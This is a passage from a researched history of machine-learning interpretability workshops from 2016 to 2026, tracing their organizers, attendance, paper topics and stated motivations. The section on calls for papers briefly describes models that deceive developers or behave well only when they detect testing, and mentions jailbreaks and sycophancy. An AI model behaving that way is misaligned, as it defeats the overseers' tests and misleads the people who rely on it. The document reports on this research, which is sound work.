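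| Mechanistic, ICML 2024 | Barez (Oxford); Chan, Yin (UC Berkeley); Geva (Tel Aviv, Google); Nanda (Google DeepMind); Tegmark (MIT) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Actionable, ICML 2025 | Geva (Tel Aviv); Haklay, Orgad, Reusch (Technion); Mosbach (McGill, Mila); Tenney (Google DeepMind); Wiegreffe (Allen Institute for AI, Washington) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanistic, NeurIPS 2025 | Adebayo (Guide Labs); Arditi (Northeastern); Barez (Oxford); Chan (METR); Geiger (Pr(Ai)²R Group); Heimersheim (FAR.AI); Lee (Harvard); Nanda (Google DeepMind); Soligo (Imperial); Wattenberg (Harvard, Google DeepMind); Wiegreffe\* (Maryland); Yin (UC Berkeley) | 7 | 2 | 3 |
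| Mechanistic, ICML 2026 | Arcuschin Moreno, Lee (no affiliations listed) | – | – | – |

A person with two affiliations counts once, under the first one listed, so Bhatt counts as nonprofit and Wattenberg as university. Counting anyone with a company tie as a company researcher would raise the later figure only from four to six. Wilson and colleagues in 2017 and Weller and colleagues in 2020 did not list employers. An asterisk marks an affiliation inferred from the person's other work around that time.

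The names follow the conferences' lists, which differ slightly from the workshops' websites. The website for the 2024 ICML workshop adds Atticus Geiger. The website for the 2025 *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* at NeurIPS omits Sarah Wiegreffe but adds Jemima Jones, who led operations, and Matthew Wearden, London director of the MATS training programme. The 2026 list is probably incomplete, because ICML gives exactly two names for many of that day's workshops.

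Most of the early organizers from companies worked at IBM or Microsoft, and most of the later ones worked at Google DeepMind. The three IBM researchers on the 2020 team also helped write the company's explanation software, AI Explainability 360. No organizer in the table listed Anthropic or OpenAI as an employer.

The university figure partly reflects the number of recent organizers who were early in their careers. PhD students and postdocs held 11 of the 25 later places, including five of the seven at Actionable Interpretability. Some soon left university research. Lawrence Chan was a PhD student at Berkeley in 2024 and worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, by the end of 2025. Others moved between universities. By June 2026, the Actionable Interpretability website listed Hadas Orgad at Harvard and Wiegreffe as an assistant professor at Maryland.

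### From economists to network researchers

The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* list five invited speakers from five fields. Susan Athey is an economist, Rich Caruana had worked with hospital data, Percy Liang studies language processing, and Hanna Wallach uses machine learning in social science. Jacob Feldman, a psychologist, had found that people have more trouble learning a category when the shortest logical rule for it is longer. His finding is directly relevant to the rule lists at the same workshop, whose designers assumed that people understand shorter rules better.

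The three invited speakers at the 2024 mechanistic workshop, David Bau, Chris Olah and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google, all studied the internals of neural networks. Ghandeharioun had helped develop Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation into a separate prompt so that a language model can describe the activation's content. The four panelists, who came from Harvard, Google DeepMind and two small research groups, also worked on neural networks.

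By 2024, the invited programme no longer included economics, psychology or social science, or the law and regulation that had dominated WHI in 2020. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks had replaced them. Liang represented language research in 2016, and Naomi Saphra did so on the 2024 panel.

The range of disciplines narrowed less abruptly than a comparison of 2016 with 2024 suggests. All three invited speakers at WHI 2017 were machine-learning researchers, although one, David Sontag, worked on medical data. NeurIPS also lists Jerry Zhu, a computer scientist at Wisconsin, as a speaker at that year's symposium. WHI's range of disciplines depended on whom the organizers invited, and in 2020 they chose a theme that called for lawyers and regulators.

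Some of the missing disciplines had moved to other workshops. On the day of the 2025 mechanistic workshop, NeurIPS also hosted Regulatable ML, on the gaps between machine-learning research and regulation, and CogInterp, whose organizers hoped for contributions from psychology, philosophy of mind and law. Feldman's work in psychology helps to predict what a person will understand, but the CogInterp organizers wanted to use cognitive science to describe what happens inside a model. Medicine was still represented at Actionable Interpretability, where Byron Wallace spoke about what, "if anything", interpretability can do for healthcare.

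The share of speakers from universities fell over time, while the share of organizers from universities rose. Three of the five speakers in 2016 came from universities, compared with one of three in 2024. None of the three keynote speakers in December 2025 did. Olah came from Anthropic, Been Kim from Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann from Transluce, a research organization she had co-founded. These numbers are small, but university organizers have good reason to invite speakers from companies that can study the internals of their own best models.

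### The people who link the two periods

Thirteen people organized the first three meetings in the table, and none of them is listed as an organizer of the later ones. Of them, only Kim appears as an invited speaker at the mechanistic or actionable workshops.

Kim was at the Allen Institute for AI when the first WHI met in June 2016. That December, Kim also helped organize the NIPS workshop in Barcelona with Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands, according to Nuit Blanche (2016). Wilson and Herlands organized the 2017 symposium, while Kim stayed with WHI. Kim had joined Google Brain by the time Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave their ICML tutorial. After WHI ended, Kim gave the first invited talk at Actionable Interpretability in July 2025 and a keynote at the mechanistic workshop that December.

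Kim remained interested in what people learn from explanations after the change of venue. Kim's July talk, listed by ICML, was partly about "agentic interpretability", in which a language model actively helps a person understand it. This is closer to the older question of what an explanation does for its reader than to reverse engineering.

Several people crossed over without having organized the early meetings:

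- Martin Wattenberg sat on the closing panel of WHI in 2018 and helped to organize the mechanistic workshop in 2025.
- Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on scrambled networks, was another of the 2025 organizers. By then Adebayo had founded a company, Guide Labs.
- Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Harsha Nori, who had each worked on experiments about whether people understand models, were both on the team that presented the refusal feature at Actionable Interpretability.
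- Olah had spoken at ICML's visualization workshop on the day of the first WHI, so in this case the person stayed with the same subject and the workshops caught up.

At least some of the earlier period's sceptics also took part in the mechanistic and actionable workshops. Adebayo and Poursabzi-Sangdeh are the clearest examples, because each had produced some of the best evidence against trusting explanations too easily.

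Nanda, Caruana and Rudin all spoke at the Interpretable AI workshop, which belonged to neither series. Nanda's talk was *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

None of the other WHI organizers is among the organizers or invited speakers of the mechanistic and actionable workshops, though they may have attended or submitted papers. Adrian Weller was still publishing at ICML in 2026. IMC Trading's *Reflections on ICML 2026 in Seoul* (2026) reviews a paper that Weller wrote with nine others on helping transformers process graphs (networks of connected points). One paper with ten authors is weak evidence of whether Weller had left interpretability.

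Some early interpretability researchers also worked with people worried about advanced AI. According to ICML, Weller helped organize another workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held on the same day as the first WHI. The other organizers included Liang, who was also speaking at WHI, and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A year later, Weller co-edited WHI's *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*.

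The recent workshops have more organizers in common. Fazl Barez, Chan, Neel Nanda and Kayo Yin helped organize the mechanistic workshop in both 2024 and 2025. Mor Geva helped organize the 2024 workshop and then Actionable Interpretability in 2025. Wiegreffe helped organize both 2025 workshops, including the mechanistic community's main one, and had earlier co-written the history of the split between that community and language researchers and criticized the split.

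### How many people came

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended in December 2025, the only attendance figure for the mechanistic workshops. WHI has no comparable figure, so the rooms are only a rough guide to how much the audience has grown. The first WHI met on the sixth floor of a Microsoft building in New York, and ICML put the 2026 mechanistic workshop in one of the large halls of a convention centre in Seoul.

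The conferences themselves have grown much larger. NeurIPS (2025) reports 5,231 attendees in 2016 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, some 24,500 of them for San Diego, where the mechanistic workshop met. ICML had 2,429 attendees in 2017. On the opening day of the 2026 conference, ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people in person, more than eight times the 2017 figure, and general registration sold out for the first time.

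Six hundred people is about 2.4% of the San Diego registrations. At ICML in 2017, the same share would have been about 60 people, who would fit in one ordinary room. The San Diego site had 55 workshops, so the average workshop would have drawn about 445 people if everyone registered there had gone to exactly one, or about 890 if everyone had gone to one on each of the two days. The true average is unknown because many people skip the workshops or move between them, but 600 was not obviously exceptional.

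Papers allow a better comparison over time, since counts exist for both periods. The attendance figures in this table come from ICML (2024).

| Workshop | People at ICML | Workshop papers | Papers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2017 | 2,429 | 9 | 3.7 |
| WHI 2018 | 5,019 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Mechanistic 2024 | 9,095 | 93 | 10.2 |

By this measure the mechanistic workshop was about three times as large as WHI relative to the conference. The real difference may be smaller, because WHI's figures come from index pages of papers posted online, which may leave some out, and because paper counts also depend on how selective the organizers are. The mechanistic workshop's organizers were fairly generous in 2024, accepting 93 of more than 140 submissions. Even so, ICML's growth alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

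### Who was in the room, and how they got there

None of these counts separates students from professors, or machine-learning researchers from doctors and lawyers. The closest thing to such a breakdown from the early period is for the smaller private meeting, separate from the conferences, where Bhatt and colleagues discussed explanations for people outside the companies that build models. Three of the 2020 WHI organizers helped run it. Of the 33 participants, 15 developed machine-learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. Only six of the 33 came from academia. The organizers chose this mix deliberately, so it doesn't show who usually attended WHI.

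Newcomers to the early workshops could learn the subject at the conference itself. Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez taught their tutorial at ICML in 2017, the same week as the second WHI. Mechanistic interpretability relied more on channels outside the conferences. Nanda announced the 2024 workshop on the Alignment Forum in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* and invited work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. On the workshop's website, the organizers welcomed people with no research experience and told authors without a university or company email address to register early, because the submission system could take two weeks to approve them.

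The 2024 organizers attributed much of the field's rapid growth to introductory guides, coding tutorials and free software. They planned a hands-on session with TransformerLens, software for examining language models, so that newcomers could try the methods that day. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) invited papers for a one-day local meeting and particularly encouraged graduate students in the region to take part.

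MATS offered a more direct route by pairing newcomers with established researchers, including Nanda. Newcomers who worked with a senior researcher could soon help organize workshops. In July 2025 Anna Soligo, a PhD student at Imperial College London, presented a poster at Actionable Interpretability with Nanda and two others. By December she and Nanda were organizing the mechanistic workshop together.

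The 2025 workshop was held at a conference of more than 20,000 people, so attending did not guarantee meeting other researchers. Three weeks beforehand, *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, 2025) asked researchers to add themselves to a public list so that others could arrange to meet them. The 2024 workshop's evening social was by invitation, and people had to apply.

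## How the methods and models in workshop papers changed, 2016–2026

Only one of the 51 papers from three interpretability meetings in 2017 and 2018 was classified as about language models, and that classification is doubtful. At Actionable Interpretability in 2025, at least 32 of 82 posters were about language models. The share of papers that examined or altered the inside of a network rose from 8% to 45%. Both comparisons come from a small count based mainly on titles.

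### How the count works

The count covers four complete lists: 9 papers in the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 25 in the symposium collection by Wilson and colleagues, 17 in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and 82 from the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, which lists one of them twice.

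Each paper has one entry for its model and one for its method, under these rules:

- The model is the one that the paper explains or examines, even if the researchers used a second model to do it. A model that reads images and writes text counts as a language model, and a diffusion model counts as an image model.
- "Post-hoc explanation" includes feature scores, counterfactuals and readable stand-ins for an opaque model.
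- "Internal analysis" includes steering and any other study of activations, weights or components.
- A paper counts as a user study only if people's behaviour or judgments are its main subject.
- Benchmarks and other tests of existing methods go with theory and criticism.
- If the title leaves the answer open, the paper goes in the last row.

Two borderline cases show how the rules work. "The Blessing of Reasoning: LLM-Based Contrastive Explanations in Black-Box Recommender Systems" (2025) uses a language model to explain a recommender system, so it is not in the language row. "Interpretable Deep Learning applied to Plant Stress Phenotyping" (2017) probably used photographs of leaves, but its title doesn't mention images, so it is in the last row for both model and method. The image figures are minimums because they leave out papers like this one.

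Almost every entry is based on the paper's title alone, or for 2017 and 2018 on the title and arXiv subject label. For five papers the title was not enough, so the entry is based on the contents: Lipton's and Offert's symposium papers, Seo and colleagues' analysis of saliency maps, and the posters by McKenzie and colleagues and by Ferreira and colleagues. The doubtful language paper, a dataset of reasoning problems, is in the language row because its arXiv label is "Computation and Language".

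| Model studied | WHI 2017 (9 papers) | Symposium 2017 (25) | WHI 2018 (17) | Actionable 2025 (82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, trees or additive models | 1 (11%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (12%) | 0 |
| Other classical models | 2 (22%) | 6 (24%) | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| Image models | 0 | 8 (32%) | 3 (18%) | 9 (11%) |
| Language models | 1 (11%) | 0 | 0 | 32 (39%) |
| Other, none or unclear | 5 (56%) | 10 (40%) | 12 (71%) | 40 (49%) |

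| Main method | WHI 2017 (9 papers) | Symposium 2017 (25) | WHI 2018 (17) | Actionable 2025 (82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | 2 (22%) | 7 (28%) | 2 (12%) | 8 (10%) |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2 (22%) | 7 (28%) | 6 (35%) | 9 (11%) |
| User study | 0 | 0 | 1 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| Internal analysis | 0 | 3 (12%) | 1 (6%) | 37 (45%) |
| Theory, criticism or tests | 2 (22%) | 3 (12%) | 6 (35%) | 7 (9%) |
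| Other or unclear | 3 (33%) | 5 (20%) | 1 (6%) | 20 (24%) |

The last row of the first table is large for different reasons in different years. Most of the 2018 papers in it present either a method for any model or a general argument about interpretability. Many of the 2025 posters in it study a particular model that their titles don't identify. Seven of those titles use terms that nearly always refer to language models, such as "emergent misalignment" and "reasoning-finetuning". Adding those seven posters to the language row would bring it to 39, or 48%.

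Another person would probably sort several papers differently, but this is unlikely to reverse the main result for methods. Even if all nine early papers with unclear methods used internal analysis, the early share would be 25%, well below 45%.

There is no column for the first WHI, in 2016, because the seven papers described earlier are a sample that favours influential work and can't support percentages. The same is true of nine of the 93 papers accepted by the 2024 mechanistic workshop, since five of the nine won prizes or honorable mentions. The 2025 and 2026 editions also have no columns, because NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025) lists no titles and ICML's entry for the 2026 edition has only an abstract.

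### What counts as evidence

The move from rule lists and saliency maps to circuits also changed what researchers have to prove. Suppose the bank's short rule list correctly predicts repayment for 720 of 1,000 past borrowers. If the bank uses the list to make decisions, the list is the model, so researchers don't have to show that it describes the model correctly. They only have to show that 72% is accurate enough and that loan officers and applicants can understand the rules.

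If the bank instead uses the list to explain its neural network, the important figure is how often the two agree. Rudin pointed out that even close agreement doesn't prove that the network reaches its decisions the same way the list does.

A saliency map is a narrower claim that certain pixels mattered to one output. Binder and colleagues used blurring to test whether a map highlighted the right pixels, but this test doesn't show what the network did with the information in them. For example, a map that highlights a dog's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their shape or texture.

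A proposed circuit is an explanation of how particular parts of a network produce a behaviour across many inputs. Tests like those of Shi and colleagues require interventions inside the model, and a user's approval of the explanation can't replace such tests.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the name circuit in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer and has no attention heads to carry a name from one position to another. They found evidence that layer 39 is a bottleneck for the task and that a convolution in that layer shifts each name one position forward. This resembles the first step of an induction head, which also copies information about each token to the next position. They described their reverse engineering as partial and their evidence as initial.

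*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the aim of complete reverse engineering as specifying a network's whole computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A rule list meets that standard as written, but a mechanistic researcher may need months of experiments to describe part of a network in comparable detail.

### Why tables became rarer, and whether human subjects did

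Rules, additive models and other classical models accounted for 12 of the 51 early papers but only one of the 82 posters. These models suit tabular data, where a column such as blood glucose means the same thing for every patient.

Text has no such columns. The seventh word may be "not" in one sentence and "hospital" in another, so a curve for the seventh word would be meaningless. Giving each word in the vocabulary its own column doesn't solve the problem, because separate contributions can't capture how "not" changes the effect of "bad", as in the LIME example. A neural network can capture this interaction, but its activations have no ready-made names, so researchers have a reason to study its internals that they don't have with a small additive model.

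There were hardly any user studies to begin with, so the count doesn't show a decline. The 2018 paper was about whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, and the 2025 poster was about crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations. These two make up 1.5% of the 133 papers, close to the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found in the wider literature and far below the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found at leading conferences. But Nauta and colleagues looked inside papers for any evaluation with users, whereas this count relies on titles, which usually mention people only when they are the main subject. Some of the other 131 papers may well contain a small experiment on people.

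People's role did change between the two papers. The 2018 participants stood in for users of a model, while crowd workers who judge whether "baseball" is a good label for a neuron help check the research itself. Internal analysis still depends heavily on this kind of human judgment. For example, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every attention head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% had several unrelated roles, a figure that depends partly on what the researchers considered unrelated.

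They also used the autoencoders to form a hypothesis about why the model has so many induction heads. Some heads seemed to need a long matching passage before predicting what comes next, while others needed only a short one. They then confirmed this with a separate, more rigorous analysis, which made it much less risky to judge the features by eye.

### Three causes

Interpretability researchers moved to language models partly because the rest of machine learning did. For the day of the second WHI, ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists nine other workshops in neighbouring rooms, one with "language" in its title. On the day of the 2024 mechanistic workshop, ICML hosted at least six others with language models or foundation models in their titles, on subjects ranging from biology to reinforcement learning. Interpretability researchers would probably have studied more language models even without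 any new ideas about interpretability.

This explains the change in models better than the change in methods, because researchers can apply LIME to text, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2016, and can test whether people understand a chatbot's explanations. But new methods also became available. Steering, sparse autoencoders or both appear in the titles of 16 of the 82 posters and none of the 51 earlier papers.

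Internal analysis accounted for three of the 11 early papers on images and three of the nine in 2025, compared with 19 of the 32 posters on language models. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the new methods spread mainly along with language models, and that better tools alone don't explain their spread.

Sparse autoencoders also work on image models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to the network in which Olah and Cammarata had studied curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Gorton found more detectors, which filled gaps in the earlier set.

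Language researchers also had shared test cases, which made their methods easier to compare. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, used the name task to compare three kinds of autoencoder. Editing the model's behaviour with the best kind worked almost as well as using features found with labelled examples. Later results from AxBench were much less favourable to steering with autoencoders. One likely reason is that researchers already knew which facts mattered in the name task, such as who the names were and where they appeared, whereas AxBench covered 500 varied concepts.

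The third cause is that a workshop attracts papers that fit its name. ICML's 2017 call for WHI listed the psychology of human concepts among its topics. The 2024 announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, welcomed anything that led to "a principled understanding of model internals". An experiment on whether borrowers understand a loan refusal would suit the first workshop but seem out of place at the second. Comparing the two series directly would therefore exaggerate how much the whole field changed.

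The Actionable Interpretability workshop is a fairer comparison because its title doesn't restrict the method. But its organizers were concerned that findings about models' internals had too little influence, so the 45% is probably too high for interpretability research in general. MINT's name selected for work on foundation models, and at least 15 of the 33 poster titles listed by NeurIPS mention language models or language generation.

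Selection explains less of the decline in image work. In their 2024 call for papers, the organizers of ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop acknowledged that much of the research focused on language models, and asked how well it applied to vision, audio, video, protein folding and reinforcement learning. But image researchers also had another venue in 2025, the workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Two of its organizers, Tamar Rott Shaham and Yossi Gandelsman, also contributed to posters at Actionable Interpretability that summer.

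The count doesn't show what percentage of the change each cause explains. The models probably changed mainly because of the general move to language models, since workshops on unrelated subjects made the same move. For methods, the effects of new tools and selection are harder to separate, because researchers who developed the tools also founded workshops for them.

### What persisted

Inherently interpretable models fell from 22% of the early papers to 10% of the 2025 posters. Nearly all the early ones were rules, trees or statistical models, while at least five of the eight in 2025 were neural networks or used concepts as an intermediate step.

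One example is DCBM, a concept bottleneck model for images. A model of this type first estimates concepts that people can name, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. Suppose that a bird classifier computes its score for "hawk" as

score = 2 × hooked beak + 1 × barred tail

If the network estimates 0.2 for the beak and 0.9 for the tail, the score is 1.3. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is hooked can change 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.9. The last step is a small additive model, so people can read and correct it, much as doctors could correct the asthma term in Caruana's model. It is harder to check how the network arrived at 0.2.

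Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders are both meant to describe activations in terms people understand. With a typical bottleneck, researchers choose the concepts before training and then test whether the model estimates them correctly, so they can miss a concept that nobody thought to include. With an autoencoder, they have to work out what each feature means after training, and they can end up with features that nobody can name. Another 2025 poster, by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, dealt with correcting concepts when the inputs differ from the training data.

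Work on additive models for tables also continued, mostly outside the mechanistic workshops. "Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles", by Kouroche Bouchiat and colleagues, was in the main track at ICML 2024 (MCML, 2024), the same conference that hosted the first mechanistic workshop. A neural additive model uses a small neural network to compute each feature's curve. Later that year, Caruana and Rudin each had a paper at the Interpretable AI workshop run by Srinivas and colleagues, as did Joseph Bloom, who had worked with Kissane on attention heads.

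Researchers also applied some early methods to new models or new data. One 2025 poster tested saliency maps on language models that can process images. DeltaSHAP adapted the method behind SHAP to hospital monitoring, where a doctor may want to know why a patient's predicted risk has just risen. Another poster used electronic health records, which are still mostly tables, and two more dealt with models for radiology and chest X-rays. Others concerned recourse, the study of what people can change to get a better decision, such as approval for a loan that a bank has refused them.

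## What the calls for papers gave as reasons, and how close they were to safety

Workshop organizers were writing about safety by 2017, but they meant misdiagnosed patients and self-driving car crashes. In the announcements compared below, alignment first clearly appears as a reason for interpretability research in 2024. Even that year, the organizers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop did not use the words "safety" or "alignment" in their call for papers, although some of them worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

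### Three meanings of safety

At the early workshops, safety mostly meant preventing the harm that follows when a doctor, judge or lender acts on a wrong prediction. The pneumonia patients with asthma could have been harmed this way. Engineers also care about reliability, meaning that a system keeps working in conditions its developers didn't test, such as unusual weather for a self-driving car. Alignment is a different problem, because a misaligned system may work very well at something its developers never intended. It may even behave properly during a test because it has detected that it is being tested.

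These concerns overlap, but they require different evidence. A doctor who can understand a small model may catch a dangerous prediction, and a car company can look for failures by testing its cars in more kinds of weather. Neither approach is enough for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

"AI safety" can refer to different concerns. The organizers of iMIMIC, a 2019 workshop on interpreting medical-imaging models at another conference, wrote that interpretability is "closely related with AI safety in healthcare". They wanted to help physicians decide whether to follow a model's prediction.

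### From doctors and judges to self-driving cars, 2016–2017

The first WHI announcement, listed on ICML's website in 2016, gave almost no reasons. The organizers called it "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning" because of new technical methods. They first mentioned doctors and judges in the 2017 text, also published by ICML, where they argued that models must be interpretable if predictions are to be "adopted, trusted, and safely used by decision makers". They also asked for work on verifying and debugging models, which is closer to reliability.

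The reasons given for the two NIPS meetings on interpretable machine learning changed in a similar way. In 2016 they were knowledge and better models. The abstract for *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* uses the example of a crime model that could guide public policy. Wilson and colleagues kept this example nearly word for word for the 2017 symposium and added one about self-driving cars. They wrote that making such cars safe would require "understanding their rare but costly mistakes". They also listed "safe AI" among related subjects, between causality and social science, without defining it. They may have had alignment in mind, but their only safety example is about reliability.

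"Now what?", held the same week, argued more fully for reliability. In their abstract on NeurIPS's website, the organizers warned that in medical diagnosis or driving "a single incorrect prediction can be very costly". A model can score well on a test by using the wrong features and then fail when conditions change, so they wanted a guarantee that it relies on the right ones. They gave equal weight to science, writing that if researchers can't check what a model has learned, "even the best predictor is of no use for scientific purposes".

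### A workshop on safety-critical uses

One 2017 NeurIPS workshop, *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*, had safety in its title. Alessandra Tosi, Alfredo Vellido and Mauricio Álvarez gave the opening remarks. NeurIPS's *First Call for Papers* (2017) scheduled the workshop for Friday 8 December in Long Beach, from 8 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., the day after the symposium.

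The organizers chose three areas: healthcare, autonomous systems, and complaints and liability in industries that rely on data. They asked how to make models easier to understand, how to involve experts from each area, and whether to "always trust our decision making process". Healthcare is mainly about safe decisions, and autonomous systems are mainly about reliability. The organizers did not raise the possibility that a system might deceive its developers or pursue its own goals.

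Liability was among the reasons partly because of the GDPR. In the longer call on the workshop's website (2017), the organizers treated the right to explanation as established, although lawyers were already disputing it. They warned that the law could threaten the use of any method that people can't understand, at least for decisions about individuals. The threat here is partly to machine learning itself, since companies might have to give up their most accurate models.

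So an interpretability workshop in 2017 could be entirely about safety and have nothing to do with alignment. The early organizers didn't discuss advanced AI, but that doesn't mean they were indifferent to safety.

### Few stated reasons, 2018–2023

WHI's announcements from the next few years are poor evidence of why anyone wanted interpretability. The 2018 call on WHI's website consists almost entirely of submission rules, though the programme included talks on fraud detection, electrocardiograms and education. In 2019 Wang and colleagues addressed people who want to solve problems with machines while keeping a human involved, and listed tools for verifying and debugging models among their topics.

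In their 2020 abstract, Weller and colleagues reused the sentence about an exciting time and added that interpretability was "a key bridge" to research on machine reasoning and planning. They didn't mention safety, law or medicine there, but they asked about the needs of lawyers and medical professionals in their fuller call. XXAI's organizers wanted models that are "both predictive and understandable", according to ICML.

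The narrower workshops of 2021 to 2023 mostly implied their reasons in their subjects, such as medical decisions or finding faults in models.

### The calls compared

The table counts a reason if organizers gave it as a purpose or asked for papers on it.

| Meeting | Sense of safety | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | None | New methods made the subject timely |
| Complex Systems, NIPS 2016 | None | Science, public policy, performance |
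| WHI 2017 | Decisions, reliability | Trust |
| Symposium, NIPS 2017 | Reliability, undefined "safe AI" | Science, ethics, public policy, performance |
| "Now what?", NIPS 2017 | Decisions, reliability | Science, performance |
| Safety-critical, NIPS 2017 | Decisions, reliability | Trust, law, ethics, privacy |
| WHI 2018 | None | None |
| Human In the Loop, ICML 2019 | Reliability | Cooperation between people and machines |
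| WHI 2020 | None | Needs of particular users, links to other AI research |
| XXAI, ICML 2020 | Reliability | Performance |
| Mechanistic, ICML 2024 | Decisions, reliability, arguably alignment | Science |
| Interpretable AI, NeurIPS 2024 | Decisions, reliability, alignment | Law, fairness, science |
| Actionable, ICML 2025 | Decisions, reliability | Fairness, performance |
| Mechanistic, NeurIPS 2025 | Reliability, alignment | Science |
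| Mechanistic, ICML 2026 | Reliability, alignment | Science |
| Actionable, COLM 2026 | Reliability, alignment | Practical use |

Reliability is the most common reason, appearing in 12 of the 16 announcements. It is also the easiest reason for different groups to share, since hospitals, car companies and alignment researchers all want systems that work as expected. Alignment is clearly a reason in four announcements, all from December 2024 or later, and law is a reason in only two, neither for a mechanistic workshop.

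### Deceptive models enter the calls, 2024–2026

The organizers of the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML wrote on its website that people "still know concerningly little" about how models do what they do. They argued that this makes it hard to rely on models in high-stakes situations or to deal with "undesirable behavior", an argument that someone with no interest in alignment could accept. The topics closest to alignment were jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

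The first clear mention of alignment came from the Interpretable AI Workshop, which argued for readable models. Its organizers began with healthcare, criminal justice and lending, as WHI might have done, then wrote that interpretability can help to "ensure safety, and align models more effectively with human intentions". But their call for papers, *Interpretability in Action* (Yadav, 2024), listed seven topics, including the ethical and legal need for interpretable models, and neither safety nor alignment was among them. By 2024, organizers may have mentioned alignment partly because readers expected it.

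For the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, the organizers asked for work on "hallucinations, biases, and adversarial robustness" and on uses in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. These were mostly problems companies already had with their products. On the 2026 edition's website, the organizers listed "model alignment" first among the improvements they wanted.

The 2025 mechanistic workshop's organizers went further on their website, writing that without a better understanding of networks, people are less able to "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". "Adversarial" could refer to human attackers, but a model deceiving people would be an alignment problem, unlike the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. They also wrote that many of the "deepest scientific mysteries in machine learning" might stay unsolved unless researchers could look inside the models.

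Both passages appeared again on the 2026 workshop's website. In a separate abstract for ICML, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno combined the two reasons, writing that the lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding". They didn't specify which kind of safety.

### What organizers and funders said elsewhere

Outside the calls, some organizers were much more direct about safety. Neel Nanda, who helped organize all three mechanistic workshops, told 80,000 Hours that examples of long-predicted dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI) were starting to appear in real systems. He wanted interpretability researchers to study these cases and say whether people should be concerned. Max Tegmark, who also helped organize the 2024 workshop, gave a talk called "Provably Safe AI" at the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025), run by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Sarah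 Schwettmann also spoke there, about a week before giving a keynote at the mechanistic workshop in the same city.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found the same concern among many newcomers to the wider mechanistic community. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported the MATS training programme. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention student societies at elite universities that discuss mechanistic interpretability and existential risk over a free meal.

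They name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders of mechanistic research. The grants are good evidence of what the funders hoped for, but weaker evidence of why the researchers did the work, because someone who wants to know how language models handle grammar can take the same grant.

Three organizers of the 2020 Workshop on Human Interpretability (WHI) had helped run a private meeting on explanations. Partnership on AI described the meeting's subject as explainable AI "in service of transparency and accountability goals". The WHI organizers' decision to invite lawyers and regulators fit those goals much better than it fit the workshop's abstract.

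In 2016 alignment researchers helped organize a different ICML workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In the abstract on ICML's website, the organizers asked how to be confident that a system that worked in the past will work on new and possibly hostile inputs, and gave autonomous driving as an example. The only hint of longer-term concerns was the aim of making AI "robust and beneficial in the long run".

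### Why a call can mislead

Organizers write a call to win a slot at the conference and then to attract papers, so they have reason to choose a purpose that many people share. ICML advised against "AI Safety" as a topic because it was too broad. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argue in their abstract, which is still worded as a proposal and begins "We propose", that the subject matters to anyone who has trained or used a neural network. An organizer worried about human extinction could sincerely make that argument without mentioning the worry.

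The mechanistic organizers also did not require authors to share their concerns. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) told authors to argue that their work "further[s] the field", which they could do without mentioning safety. Its 2026 notice invited papers on "all aspects" of the subject.

Organizers can also exaggerate in their calls, because mentioning an important use is easy. WHI's organizers wrote about doctors, judges and executives in 2017, but most of that year's nine papers presented methods or data, and Bhatt and colleagues later found that explanations mainly reached engineers. Similarly, a paper accepted in 2025 by a workshop whose call mentions deceptive models may have nothing to do with deception.

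Organizers also reused earlier texts. The sentence about an exciting time appeared in the WHI announcements of 2016, 2017 and 2020, and the crime example was used for two NIPS meetings. Repeated wording is therefore weak evidence that the organizers reconsidered their reasons that year. New wording, such as the mention of self-driving cars in 2017 or deceptive behaviour in 2025, is stronger evidence.

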